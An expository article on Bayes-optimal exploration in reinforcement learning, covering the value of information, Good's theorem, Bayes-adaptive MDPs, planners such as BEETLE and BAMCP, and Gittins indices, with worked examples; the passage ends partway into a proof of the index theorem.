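# Bayes-optimal exploration and the cost of information in reinforcement learning agents

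## What exploration costs and what information is worth

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. The agent chooses an action, receives an observation and a reward from the environment, and adjusts its later choices to collect as much reward as it can over time. At first it does not know which actions yield high reward, and usually it can find out only by taking them. At each step it can exploit, by taking the action that looks best on present evidence, or explore, by taking another action that may turn out to be better. Exploring yields information, but the agent gives up some of the reward it could expect from exploiting.

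William R. Thompson wrote about this problem with medical trials in mind in 1933, before reinforcement learning was a field. Once one drug begins to look better, a doctor who keeps assigning treatments without regard to the results harms the patients who get the other one, but switching too early risks settling on the worse drug for good. When to switch depends on how many patients are still to come and what the doctor believed about the drugs beforehand.

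### States, policies and bandits

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) give the example of a racing game in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The state includes the track on the screen, the car's speed and the time since the start. The actions are direction, speed and braking, and the reward is 1 at the finish and 0 everywhere else. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state.

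Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every round of delay, so with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that is 15 rounds away counts as 0.86. In the racing game, a discount factor below 1 is the agent's only reason to hurry, since the reward for finishing is 1 whenever the car gets there. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, treats 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, an agent with γ = 0.99 has about 100 rounds left on average. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) accordingly uses 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon of a problem that has no fixed end.

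Exploration matters only when an agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards of its MDP. If it knows both, it can in principle compute the best policy before it acts. The simplest case is the bandit, an MDP with a single state. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A multi-armed bandit has several levers ("arms"), each with its own unknown payout. Pulling an arm affects only the agent's reward and knowledge, so the same arms are available in the next round.

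### Beliefs and regret

In a simple two-armed bandit, the known arm gives a reward of 6 every round. The unknown arm gives either 10 every round, with probability 0.1, or 0 every round, so a single try reveals which. This example can be worked by hand, and most disagreements about exploration show up in it or in a slight variation on it.

The probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 are the agent's prior, the weights it gives to the possible worlds before it sees any data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying each world's weight by the probability of the observation in that world, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. In the example, one payment of 10 raises the weight of the better world from 0.1 to 1. Evidence is usually less decisive. For instance, an arm may win or lose at some fixed but unknown rate, with the agent initially treating all rates as equally likely.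 For this case, Murphy gives the probability of a win on the next pull, after w wins and l losses, as (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), so a first win raises it only from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent's current posterior is called a belief state when it is part of the situation from which the agent plans.

Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knew the best policy from the start. It depends on which world the agent is in. Two common ways to reduce it to one number are to average it over the prior and to take its largest value across all possible worlds. The two methods give different results in the two-option example over ten rounds.

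| Plan | Regret if the unknown option pays 10 | Regret if it pays 0 | Average over the prior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the unknown option | 40 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Try it once, then keep the better option | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |

An agent that minimises average regret does not try the unknown option, but an agent that must pick one of these plans and minimises worst-case regret does. Minimising average regret is equivalent to maximising expected reward, because no policy can change what the fully informed agent would have earned. The worst-case criterion is attractive mainly because it needs no prior, and the figure of 0.1 therefore does not affect the last column. Theorists who study regret mostly ask how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. Regret grows in proportion to T if an agent keeps making the same mistake at a steady rate, whereas good bandit algorithms keep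 worst-case regret roughly proportional to the square root of T.

### Good's theorem

Suppose the agent could inspect the unknown option before the first round at no cost. Without the inspection, its best choice is the known option, which yields 6 a round. With the inspection, it collects 10 a round with probability 0.1 and 6 with probability 0.9, an average of 6.4. The value of information is the gain in expected reward from being able to act on an observation, before subtracting the cost of the observation. Here it is 0.4 a round.

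The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative when the evidence is free. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one chance of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given a longer list of facts. If each number is correct relative to its evidence, Ayer asked, why prefer the one based on more evidence? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) works through Good's answer and shows that several others had come close to it earlier. Frank Ramsey had a version in an unpublished note from the 1920s, Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

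The proof is short. Let an observation have possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, with probabilities P(eₖ), and let U(a | eₖ) be the expected reward of act a once the agent has updated on the result eₖ. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act to serve for all the results, and expects

maxₐ Σₖ P(eₖ) U(a | eₖ).

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, and expects

Σₖ P(eₖ) maxₐ U(a | eₖ).

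The uninformed agent's act, a*, is still available to the informed agent whatever the observation shows, so the act the informed agent picks has at least the expected reward of a*. Averaging over the possible results with the same weights, the informed agent's expected reward is therefore at least as large as the uninformed agent's. The two are equal only if some single act is best whatever the observation shows. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow illustrate the same step in *Don’t Look Now* with taxes. A US government that can give every state the tax regime that suits it best cannot end up with less total income than one that must impose a single regime on them all.

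The guarantee holds only in expectation, calculated from the agent's beliefs before it makes the observation. A bettor who follows a bad racing tip may still lose money he would have kept by ignoring it. The guarantee also holds for an agent with a poor prior, but only in expectation under that prior. Within these limits, the result extends to agents that act over many steps. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that the expected value of an agent's best next action cannot fall when the agent conditions on a larger set of its own past observations.

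### What the theorem assumes

The observation has to be free, and Ahmed and Salow take "free" broadly, as excluding any cost in money, time or opportunity.

The agent must also update by Bayes' rule, choose the best act afterwards, and be certain in advance that it will do both. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the negation of whatever an experiment shows. The theorem gives this prisoner no reason to run the experiment. *Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth 2023) argues that even agents who are merely uncertain how they will update can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information.

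The proof also assumes, less obviously, that the possible results exclude one another. Ahmed and Salow describe a glance at an unmarked clock with sixty positions, precise only to within one position on either side. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the observer comes to favour "even" when the truth is odd. If the hand points at an even position, the observer comes to favour "odd". If offered a bet on either parity that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, the observer will buy the losing one after every glance, and so would do better not to look. Philosophers dispute whether a glance teaches exactly this much, but the case shows how much the proof assumes about evidence.

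Finally, the guarantee requires that looking leave the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. In Schwarz's example, a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography can look up the villain before choosing, but doing so would ruin the novel. Other agents may also respond to what someone knows. Where actions alter the probabilities of the states, as they can in games, more information can lower expected utility, a failure that *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) traces to work by Skyrms in 1984. The guarantee can also fail when the process being observed changes over time. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (2026) deals with a decision maker who gathers observations through her own actions and then makes one final choice. Further observations never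 hurt her if the process she watches is stationary, meaning that its overall probabilities do not drift, but otherwise their value can be negative at every step.

### Why a learning agent has to pay

A reinforcement learning agent may well update correctly, but it usually can't observe without giving up reward or affecting its environment, because its observations are by-products of its actions. To see an arm's reward, it has to pull that arm and forgo whatever the best arm known so far would have yielded in that round. In an MDP with several states, the action also moves the agent to another state, from which the way back may be long. Good's theorem therefore doesn't justify exploration in general. The agent has to judge whether an observation is worth the reward it would give up to get it.

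In the two-option example, the unknown option has an expected reward of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so trying it gives up 6 − 1 = 5 in expected reward in the present round. With probability 0.1, the agent then discovers an option that is better by 4 and uses it from then on, which adds an expected 0.4 to each later round. Over N rounds, trying is better if 0.4 × (N − 1) is greater than 5. This first happens at N = 14, where the expected total reward is 84.2 with trying and 84 without. With an endless run of discounted rounds, the later gains add up to 0.4 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5 when γ is above 12.5/13.5, or about 0.926. At γ = 0.9 the information is worth 3.6, so the agent should stay with the known option. At γ = 0.95 it is worth 7.6, so the agent should try the unknown one.

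If a try is worth making, the agent should make it immediately, since each round of delay leaves one less round in which to use any discovery. An agent that compares only the expected rewards for the current round, 6 against 1, never tries, however many rounds remain. Even when trying is correct, it fails nine times out of ten. Hirling and colleagues find that future rewards also favor exploration in a bandit with two coins of uncertain bias. Over a range of beliefs, the optimal policy picks the coin that the agent currently thinks is worse, and this range widens as the discount factor rises.

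### Four prices

In the basic example, the agent gives up reward to try the unknown option, and it gives up less the closer that option looks to the best one. If the prior probability of the better world had been 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent would have given up only 1 by trying the option and gained 2 in each later round, so two rounds would have been enough to justify the try.

An inspection fee works differently, because the agent pays it without having to take the option. If the agent could inspect the unknown option before a run of 14 rounds, the information would be worth 14 × 0.4 = 5.6, and the agent should buy it at any lower fee. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) includes a case with 14 options and a charge for each inspection, which an agent faced before and after training. Both versions found the same leading option, worth 93.29, in the first few inspections. The untrained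 version inspected all 14, paid 134 and finished at −40.71. The trained version stopped after eight, paid 27 and finished at 66.29. The untrained version spent the extra 107 on information that did not change its choice, and Good's proof shows that such information is worth zero.

Processing data takes effort even when the agent already has the data. I. J. Good treated consulting existing evidence as one more observation, worth making if the effort is negligible. For an agent with a vast memory or a long calculation ahead of it, the effort is often not negligible, so the agent has to choose what to work out. The number of bits it would gain is a poor guide to that choice. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves this with a decision that requires two guesses. Suppose one guess is about a fair coin and the other is about an event with probability 0.1, and a wrong guess about the event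 loses a hundred times as much as a wrong guess about the coin. Working out the coin yields 1 bit and working out the event yields about 0.47, yet the answer about the event is worth twenty times as much. Changing the stakes can make this mismatch arbitrarily large.

Exploration can also do irreversible harm. In the two-option example, a bad try lowers the agent's reward for one round, after which it goes back to collecting 6. Some mistakes land the agent in a trap, a state of low reward that it can enter but never leave, so the loss continues through all the remaining rounds. A long future makes a single poor round easy to justify, but it also means the agent loses more if it falls into a trap. Common practice takes little account of this difference. In continuous control, where the actions are quantities such as forces, programmers often make an agent explore by adding random noise to its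 actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) lists designing exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning together as an open problem.

Researchers have developed five main views of how an agent should handle these costs. Planning over beliefs treats the agent's belief state as part of the state of the world, which gives a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what the agent will learn along the way. Index rules compute a number for each option from that option alone, and the agent takes the option with the highest number. In information-directed sampling, the agent weighs its expected regret at every step against the information it expects to gain about which action is best. In rational inattention, the agent chooses how much information to acquire, at a cost usually proportional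 to the uncertainty the information removes. The fifth view starts from the possibility of irreversible harm. The agent explores only where it can undo its mistakes, and everywhere else it either keeps to what it has good evidence is harmless or asks for help.

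## The case for planning over beliefs

Programmers can make an agent explore by adding random actions or by giving it a bonus, an extra reward for visiting states it has rarely seen. An agent that plans over its beliefs needs neither, because its plan already counts the later reward that an early discovery makes possible. It therefore explores as much as its prior warrants. Duff and Barto wrote in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that, for anyone willing to adopt a Bayesian perspective, the conflict between exploring and exploiting has "already been resolved, in principle". They added "in principle" because such a plan is difficult to compute, and most research on this view has focused on that difficulty.

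### A plan for two rounds

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms in each of two rounds. The known arm always gives a reward of 0.55. The unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, and 0 otherwise, with all probabilities equally likely at first. The chance of getting a 1 from the unknown arm is 1/2 on the first pull, then 2/3 after a 1 or 1/3 after a 0, by the formula Murphy gives for this case.

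Taking the known arm twice yields 1.10. If the agent starts with the unknown arm, it expects 1/2 from the first round. After a win it should stay, which yields an expected 2/3. After a loss it should switch and collect 0.55. The total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 0.55) = 1.108.

The agent should therefore try the unknown arm first, even though it looks worse. This lowers the expected reward by 0.05 in the first round but raises it by 1/2 × (2/3 − 0.55), or about 0.058, in the second. The calculation includes no separate bonus for learning.

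If the known arm pays p instead of 0.55, the two plans are equally good when 2p = 1/2 + 1/3 + p/2, so the break-even payment is p = 5/9, or about 0.556. Above that, the agent should leave the unknown arm alone. With a single round, the break-even payment is 1/2, and with three rounds the same kind of calculation gives 13/22, or about 0.591. A longer future thus justifies more exploration without anyone adjusting a setting. (For an endless run of discounted rounds, the break-even payment is the Gittins index.)

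Berry's *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* proves that, for two independent arms with unknown success rates and any number of rounds, if pulling an arm was optimal and it wins, pulling it again is optimal. Switching after a loss is not always optimal, because with many rounds left a single loss may be too little evidence to give up on an arm.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The two-round calculation treats "after a win" and "after a loss" as different situations, even though the arms are the same in both. A Bayes-adaptive MDP extends this to any MDP. Each of its states, often called a hyperstate, pairs the state of the world with the agent's belief state. The two-option example has one state of the world and three belief states, in which the agent gives the better world a probability of 0.1, 1 or 0.

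*A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) sets out the construction for an agent that knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. For every state s and action a, the agent keeps a count φ(s, a, s′) for each possible next state s′. The starting counts express its prior, and each transition it observes adds 1 to the matching count. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the uniform prior on an arm's rate from two possible outcomes to several. A Dirichlet prior always leads to a Dirichlet posterior, so the agent only has to store the counts.

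To predict where an action will lead, the agent divides one count by the total:

P(s′ | s, a, φ) = φ(s, a, s′) / Σ φ(s, a, s″), summing over all next states s″.

This is the posterior predictive probability. If the counts for two possible next states are 3 and 1, the agent gives the first a probability of 3/4. If it takes the action and arrives there, the counts become 4 and 1 and the probability rises to 4/5. The transition fully determines the new counts. The agent therefore knows every transition probability of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, even though it doesn't know those of the world, and the standard theory of MDPs applies. In particular, the best achievable value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

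V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, φ) V(s′, φ′) ], summing over all next states s′.

Here V(s, φ) is the highest expected discounted reward from the hyperstate onwards, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and φ′ is the set of counts after adding the transition from s to s′. If the agent doesn't know the rewards either, it keeps a posterior over them and uses the expected reward for R. A policy that reaches this value in every hyperstate is Bayes-optimal.

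All the exploration comes from the difference between the old belief φ and the new belief φ′. Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) point out in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that replacing φ′ with φ on the right-hand side of the equation results in pure exploitation. The agent still updates its beliefs after every real observation, but it doesn't account for future updates when it plans.

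In the two-option example with γ = 0.95, the known option is worth 6/(1 − γ) = 120 in total, and an option known to pay 10 is worth 200. Trying the unknown option is therefore worth 1 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 120) = 122.6, which is more than 120. An agent that keeps its belief fixed at 0.1 throughout the plan calculates the value of trying as only 1 + 0.95 × 120 = 115, so it never tries the unknown option and never learns whether it pays 10.

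Ignoring the belief state can lose far more reward than this. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), on reasoning in language models, describes a tree in which each node branches in two. After T moves the agent reaches one of 2ᵀ leaves, one of which holds a reward of 1, and it may return to the root and try again. An agent that tracks its beliefs rules out each empty leaf and always finds the reward eventually. A policy that assigns one fixed move to each node reaches the same leaf on every attempt, so it finds the reward with probability 1/2ᵀ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten moves.

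### From Bellman to Duff

In 1959, Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba applied Bellman's general method for solving such equations to learning. They paired the state of the system with an "information pattern", a summary of its history. Around the same time, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied what he called dual control, in which each action both steers a system and reveals something about it. J. J. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* is a standard source for the formulation with unknown transition probabilities.

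In 1965 Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller at MIT suggested a shortcut in which the agent computes the best policy for the average of its current beliefs, takes one action, updates its beliefs and repeats. They also saw that if a very good policy looks bad at the start, this agent may never gather the evidence that would correct the impression. Duff and Barto connect this to a known problem in control theory, where a controller can settle into behavior that produces the same observations whether its estimates are true or false.

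The name "Bayes-adaptive MDP" comes from Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), which covers ways to compute or approximate solutions to these MDPs. Duff defined optimal learning with respect to a distribution of environments that the agent is likely to encounter, so an optimal agent may still perform poorly in some of them.

### Why exact planning fails

Bellman called the computational difficulty the problem of the expanding grid. Duff and Barto give the example of dividing twenty flips between two coins of unknown bias. Each flip involves a choice of two coins and has two possible results, so there are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. But only the numbers of heads and tails for each coin matter, which leaves 10,626 belief states. A computer can easily work backward through these from the last flip.

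An MDP with several states is much harder. With five states and two actions there are 50 counts, and each step can continue in up to ten ways, so ten steps allow up to ten billion histories. Merging histories that share the same counts helps less than it did for the coins because there are many more counts to match. Ross and colleagues note that the number of reachable hyperstates grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. Faster computers have not removed this obstacle. *EUBRL* (2025) still describes full planning as typically intractable and names planning on the average model, the 1965 shortcut, as a simple alternative.

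### BEETLE

One way around the problem is to do the difficult computation before the agent starts to act. BEETLE, an algorithm by Poupart and colleagues, does this by relying on a property of the value function's shape that the two-round case illustrates.

One plan is to try the unknown arm, then stay with it after a win or switch to the known arm after a loss. If the unknown arm's true rate is θ, the plan earns θ on average in the first round. In the second, it averages θ with probability θ and 0.55 with probability 1 − θ. The expected total is θ² + 0.45θ + 0.55, a polynomial in θ. Taking the known arm twice has an expected total of 1.10 for any θ. To choose between the plans, the agent averages each expected total over its current belief about θ and picks the plan with the higher average. Under the uniform prior, θ averages 1/2 and θ² averages 1/3, so the first plan's value is again 1.108.

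Poupart and colleagues proved that the same holds for any problem with finitely many states and actions and a finite number of steps. Each plan's value is a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities, and the optimal value at any belief is the highest average of these polynomials under that belief. Each further step of planning multiplies the number of terms, so BEETLE replaces every new polynomial with a close approximation built from a fixed set of functions. It also improves the plan only at a sample of beliefs that the agent could plausibly reach. The experiments used 2,000 sampled beliefs and 200 fixed functions. The optimization took minutes to about an hour, and the agent then chose each action in less than 0.3 seconds.

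One test used a chain of five states. One action moves the agent along the chain towards a reward of 10 at the far end, and the other returns it to the start for a reward of 2. With probability 0.2 the agent slips and takes the other action instead. The experiment compared BEETLE with an agent that plans on its average belief, using three versions of the problem that differ in how much the agent has to learn. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 steps. An agent that knows the true probabilities has an expected total of 3,677.

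| What the agent has to learn | Unknown parameters | Planning on the average belief | BEETLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slip probability, shared by both actions | 1 | 3,642 | 3,650 |
| A separate slip probability for each action | 2 | 3,257 | 3,648 |
| Every transition probability | 40 | 3,078 | 1,754 |

With one shared slip probability, every action is equally informative, so there is no reason to explore and planning on the average belief is optimal. With separate probabilities, the agent learns about an action only by taking it, and BEETLE's advantage comes from exploring. The approximation fails in the last row, where 2,000 sampled beliefs cover too little of what the agent may come to believe about 40 unknowns. BEETLE does much worse there than the agent that never explores on purpose. Starting it with a prior equivalent to about 30 correct observations of each action in each state brought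 its total to 3,656.

### BAMCP

The alternative is to plan while acting, and only from the agent's current hyperstate. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced the best-known planner of this kind, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP). It builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good an action is by simulating many possible continuations and is the method behind strong Go programs.

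Before every real action, BAMCP grows a tree whose root is the present hyperstate. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at every node the action with the highest score

Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average return of that action in earlier simulations, N counts the visits to the node, n counts how often the search chose the action there, and c is a constant. The second term sends the search towards continuations that it has seldom examined. It is a bonus for exploration, but only for exploration inside the simulations. The real action is simply the one with the highest Q at the root. When a simulation leaves the tree, BAMCP adds a node and finishes with a rough default policy, learned from the agent's real experience so far. It then uses the resulting return to update the averages along the path.

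Applying tree search directly would require updating the agent's beliefs at every simulated step, which takes a lot of computation for all but the simplest priors. BAMCP avoids these updates with root sampling. It draws one complete set of transition probabilities from the posterior at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout.

BAMCP doesn't need to update beliefs within a simulation, because the search tree sorts simulations by their outcomes, which has the same effect. Suppose each simulation draws a rate θ for the unknown arm from the uniform prior and pulls the arm twice. Simulations with a high θ win the first pull more often, so they are overrepresented at the node "after one win". Among the simulations at that node, the second pull wins 2/3 of the time, as Bayes' rule requires. For this to work, the action at a node may depend on the simulated history but not on the drawn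 θ. In Thompson sampling, by contrast, the agent draws one world and acts as if it were true.

Even drawing one complete world can be slow when the world is large, so BAMCP also samples lazily, drawing the transition probabilities for a state and action only when a simulation reaches them. This made planning 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. It also made planning possible on an infinite grid with unknown rewards, where a complete draw would have contained infinitely many numbers.

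Guez and colleagues proved that, with enough simulations, BAMCP's estimate at the root comes as close as desired to the Bayes-optimal value. They checked this on bandits whose exact solution is known. They also compared BAMCP with the leading methods of the time. BFS3 is another tree search over beliefs, SBOSS combines several sampled models optimistically, and BEB plans on the average model with a bonus for rarely tried actions. The figures are total rewards, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step.

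| Problem | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 387.6 | 382.2 | 371.5 | 386 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 72.9 | 66 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 32.7 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 10 |
| Maze, 264 states | 965.2 | 240.9 | 671.3 | 184.6 |

On the double loop the bonus does almost as well as planning, but in the maze it earns less than a fifth as much. BEB also needed a different bonus for each problem to reach these scores, whereas BAMCP used the same constant c for all four. The problems are tiny by present standards, and the table mainly shows how planning over beliefs first became competitive. However, BAMCP has no guarantee on how much reward its search loses when time is limited, and the search can go wrong for a long time if the best plan requires passing through a stretch of low rewards.

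### Planners since BAMCP

BAMCP's search tree stores a separate value for each simulated history, even when two histories lead to the same belief. Two years later, in *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*, Guez, Heess and colleagues replaced the tree with a function that gives similar values to similar beliefs. Their planner draws a few possible worlds from the posterior and represents each belief by the weights that belief assigns to those worlds. It needed far fewer simulations than BAMCP to find good decisions in a bandit problem. It could also handle continuous states, and learned to balance a pendulum after a few seconds of interaction.

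Later work mostly represents the possible worlds with neural networks, commonly by training several to predict what the environment will do. The belief state is then a short list of weights, one per network, which the agent adjusts according to how well each network predicted the latest observation. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines these weights with tree search for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) also treats learning from recorded data as a Bayes-adaptive problem.

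*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) extends BAMCP to tasks such as visiting three places in a given order. The right action in these tasks depends on how much of the task the agent has already done, so the extended planner adds a record of progress to the hyperstate. After 75 training episodes on a slippery 10 × 10 grid, it completed the three-place task 99.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for standard BAMCP. A comparable method without a model of the environment needed 125 episodes to do about as well as the extended planner.

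Hau and Abate also gave their planner a small extra reward for each part of the task it completed. Without this, its success rate after 75 episodes was 5.7%. They chose the extra reward so that it leaves the best policies unchanged, so an exact planner would not need it. But a search that looks only a limited number of steps ahead may never find the final reward, and then it has nothing to plan for. The claim that exploration needs no added incentive is therefore true of the exact solution but only partly true of the programs that approximate it.

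de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, give up exact beliefs as well. A neural network reads the agent's history and outputs an approximate belief, having learned from many training tasks what kinds of world to expect. The planner then simulates a group of possible futures side by side. At each step it drops the less promising ones and copies the others, while the simulated beliefs change along with the simulated observations. de Vries and colleagues note that recent planners with learned beliefs had left out this last part, which is what makes a plan count its own future learning.

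More planning did not always help. In a gridworld with uncertain rewards, going from 8 simulated futures one step deep to 32 futures four steps deep clearly improved the agent. In a task of finding the maximum of an unknown function, going from 8 to 32 futures made it slightly worse. The suggested explanation is that using fewer futures makes the agent's choices noisier, which led it to collect more varied data during training. If so, part of the exploration came from errors in the planner. We can learn little from a comparison with a model-free method, because that method failed to learn at all, possibly due to poor tuning.

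### Hidden states

So far the agent has always known which state it is in, but often it doesn't. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms and has to infer the illness. The standard model for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on the hidden state. Ross and colleagues extended it to handle unknown transition and observation probabilities, forming the Bayes-adaptive POMDP. Its hyperstates contain the hidden state, the transition counts φ, and counts ψ of how often each state produces each observation.

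The new difficulty is that the agent can't be sure which count to increase. In one test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen before it opens a door, but it doesn't know how reliable its hearing is. It starts with counts of 5 correct and 3 wrong reports for each position of the tiger, so it estimates that its hearing is 62.5% reliable, although the true figure is 85%. If it hears the tiger on the left, either the tiger is there and the count of correct reports for the left should rise to 6, or the tiger is on the right and the count of wrong reports for the right should rise to 4. The agent has to keep both possibilities, with weights of 5/8 and 3/8 if it had no earlier reason to favor either door. Each new observation can split them again, so with S hidden states the agent can have up to Sᵗ⁺¹ possibilities to keep after t steps.

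Ross and colleagues found two ways to limit this. The agent can keep only a fixed number of possibilities, for example the most probable ones. It can also cap the counts, because another observation hardly matters once they are large. One more observation moves a probability from 1/2 to 2/3 when the counts are 1 and 1, but only to 101/201 when they are 100 and 100. They proved that a high enough cap keeps the loss of expected reward below any chosen amount. The capped problem is finite, though usually still too large to solve exactly. An agent that plans in this model weighs an action's reward against how much the action helps it identify the present state and learn the probabilities.

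### What the optimum guarantees

The strongest argument for planning over beliefs is that no other way of acting has a higher expected total reward under the agent's prior. Every exploration rule, whether it uses bonuses, random actions or Thompson sampling, is a policy that chooses actions based on the agent's history, and the Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the best such policy. An alternative can still be better in practice if it takes less computation or if the prior is wrong. In the infinite grid, for instance, BAMCP earned less reward when Guez and colleagues gave it a prior with the row and column parameters swapped.

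Even when the prior is correct on average, the Bayes-optimal plan is best only on average. In the two-round example, trying the unknown arm earns θ² + 0.45θ + 0.55, which exceeds 1.10 only if θ is above 0.55. The plan is therefore the worse choice in 55% of the worlds the agent considers possible. It is optimal because its gains in the other 45% outweigh these losses. If the unknown arm never wins, the plan earns 0.55 in total, half of what the known arm would earn, and if it always wins, the plan earns 2.

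The guarantee also doesn't imply that the agent will eventually learn the truth. In the two-option example with γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy is to take the known option in every round. If the unknown option yields 10, the agent misses out on 4 per round for as long as it acts. Its observations never change its belief of 0.1, so it has no reason to switch.

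## The case for pricing each option separately

An agent that plans over its beliefs has to consider every combination of beliefs it might come to hold. With ten unrelated options and 100 possible beliefs about each, there are 100¹⁰ combinations. For one class of problems, though, the agent can find the Bayes-optimal policy without considering the combinations. It computes a number for each option from that option alone, then takes the option with the highest number. In this example, it solves ten problems with 100 beliefs each. John Gittins and a colleague, Jones, presented this number, now called the Gittins index, at a statistics meeting in Budapest in 1972.

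Few people had expected such a shortcut to exist. Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, retells a story in which one eminent researcher asked another what he would say if told that someone had solved the multi-armed bandit problem. The other replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

### The index of an option

The shortcut works only if the agent uses one option per round, the reward depends only on that option's state, and the states of the other options don't change. In a bandit, an option's state is the agent's belief about it, which changes only when the agent sees its reward. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per round, and there is no fixed last round.

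Suppose the agent uses one option for a while and then stops. It can choose any stopping rule τ, as long as it can recognize the moment to stop when it comes. (Weber's example of a rule that fails this test is a recipe for toast: wait until it starts to smoke, then take it out seven seconds earlier.) The Gittins index is

G = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) ] / E[ 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1) ].

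The numerator is the expected discounted reward before the agent stops, and the denominator is the expected discounted number of rounds. The index is therefore the highest average reward per round that the agent can get from the option by choosing when to stop.

In the two-option example, the best rule for the unknown option is to stop after one round if it yields 0 and never stop if it yields 10. With γ = 0.95, the rounds after the first have a total weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The expected discounted reward is 1 + 0.1 × 10 × 19 = 20, and the expected discounted number of rounds is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, so the index is 20/2.9, or about 6.9. The known option always yields 6, so its index is 6, and the agent should try the unknown option even though its mean reward is 1. The gap between 1 and 6.9 comes entirely from being able to quit, because an agent that had to keep the unknown option forever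 would average 1 per round.

For other discount factors, the index of the unknown option is 1/(1 − 0.9γ). This is about 5.3 at γ = 0.9 and 9.2 at γ = 0.99, and it passes 6 at γ ≈ 0.926, the same threshold as in the direct calculation. The formula doesn't include the known option's payment, so if that payment changed to 7, the agent would only need to compare 7 with the index it had already calculated, which is 6.9 at γ = 0.95.

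Weber gives a second definition that leads to the same number. The index is the sure payment per round at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that payment forever and starting with the uncertain option, with the right to switch to the sure payment at any time. A sure 6.897 per round is worth 6.897 × 20 = 137.9 in total. Trying the uncertain option first is worth 1 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 137.9), which is also 137.9.

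Pricing each option separately helps when several options are unknown. Suppose a third option yields 8 every round with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. Its index at γ = 0.95 is 4/(1 − 0.5 × 0.95), or about 7.6, so the agent should try it first. If it yields 8, the agent keeps it and never tries the option that might yield 10, whose index is 6.9. If it yields 0, the agent tries the other unknown option, then returns to the known one if that fails too. This plan is worth 138.2, whereas starting with the option that might yield 10 is worth 137.1, even if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

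### Why the highest index is the right choice

The theorem has many proofs. Weber presents a 2003 proof by Dumitriu, Tetali and Winkler that uses a game of golf. A golfer has several balls on a course. Each stroke has a cost and sends the ball he hits to a random new position. The game ends when any ball goes into the hole, and he wants the lowest expected total cost.

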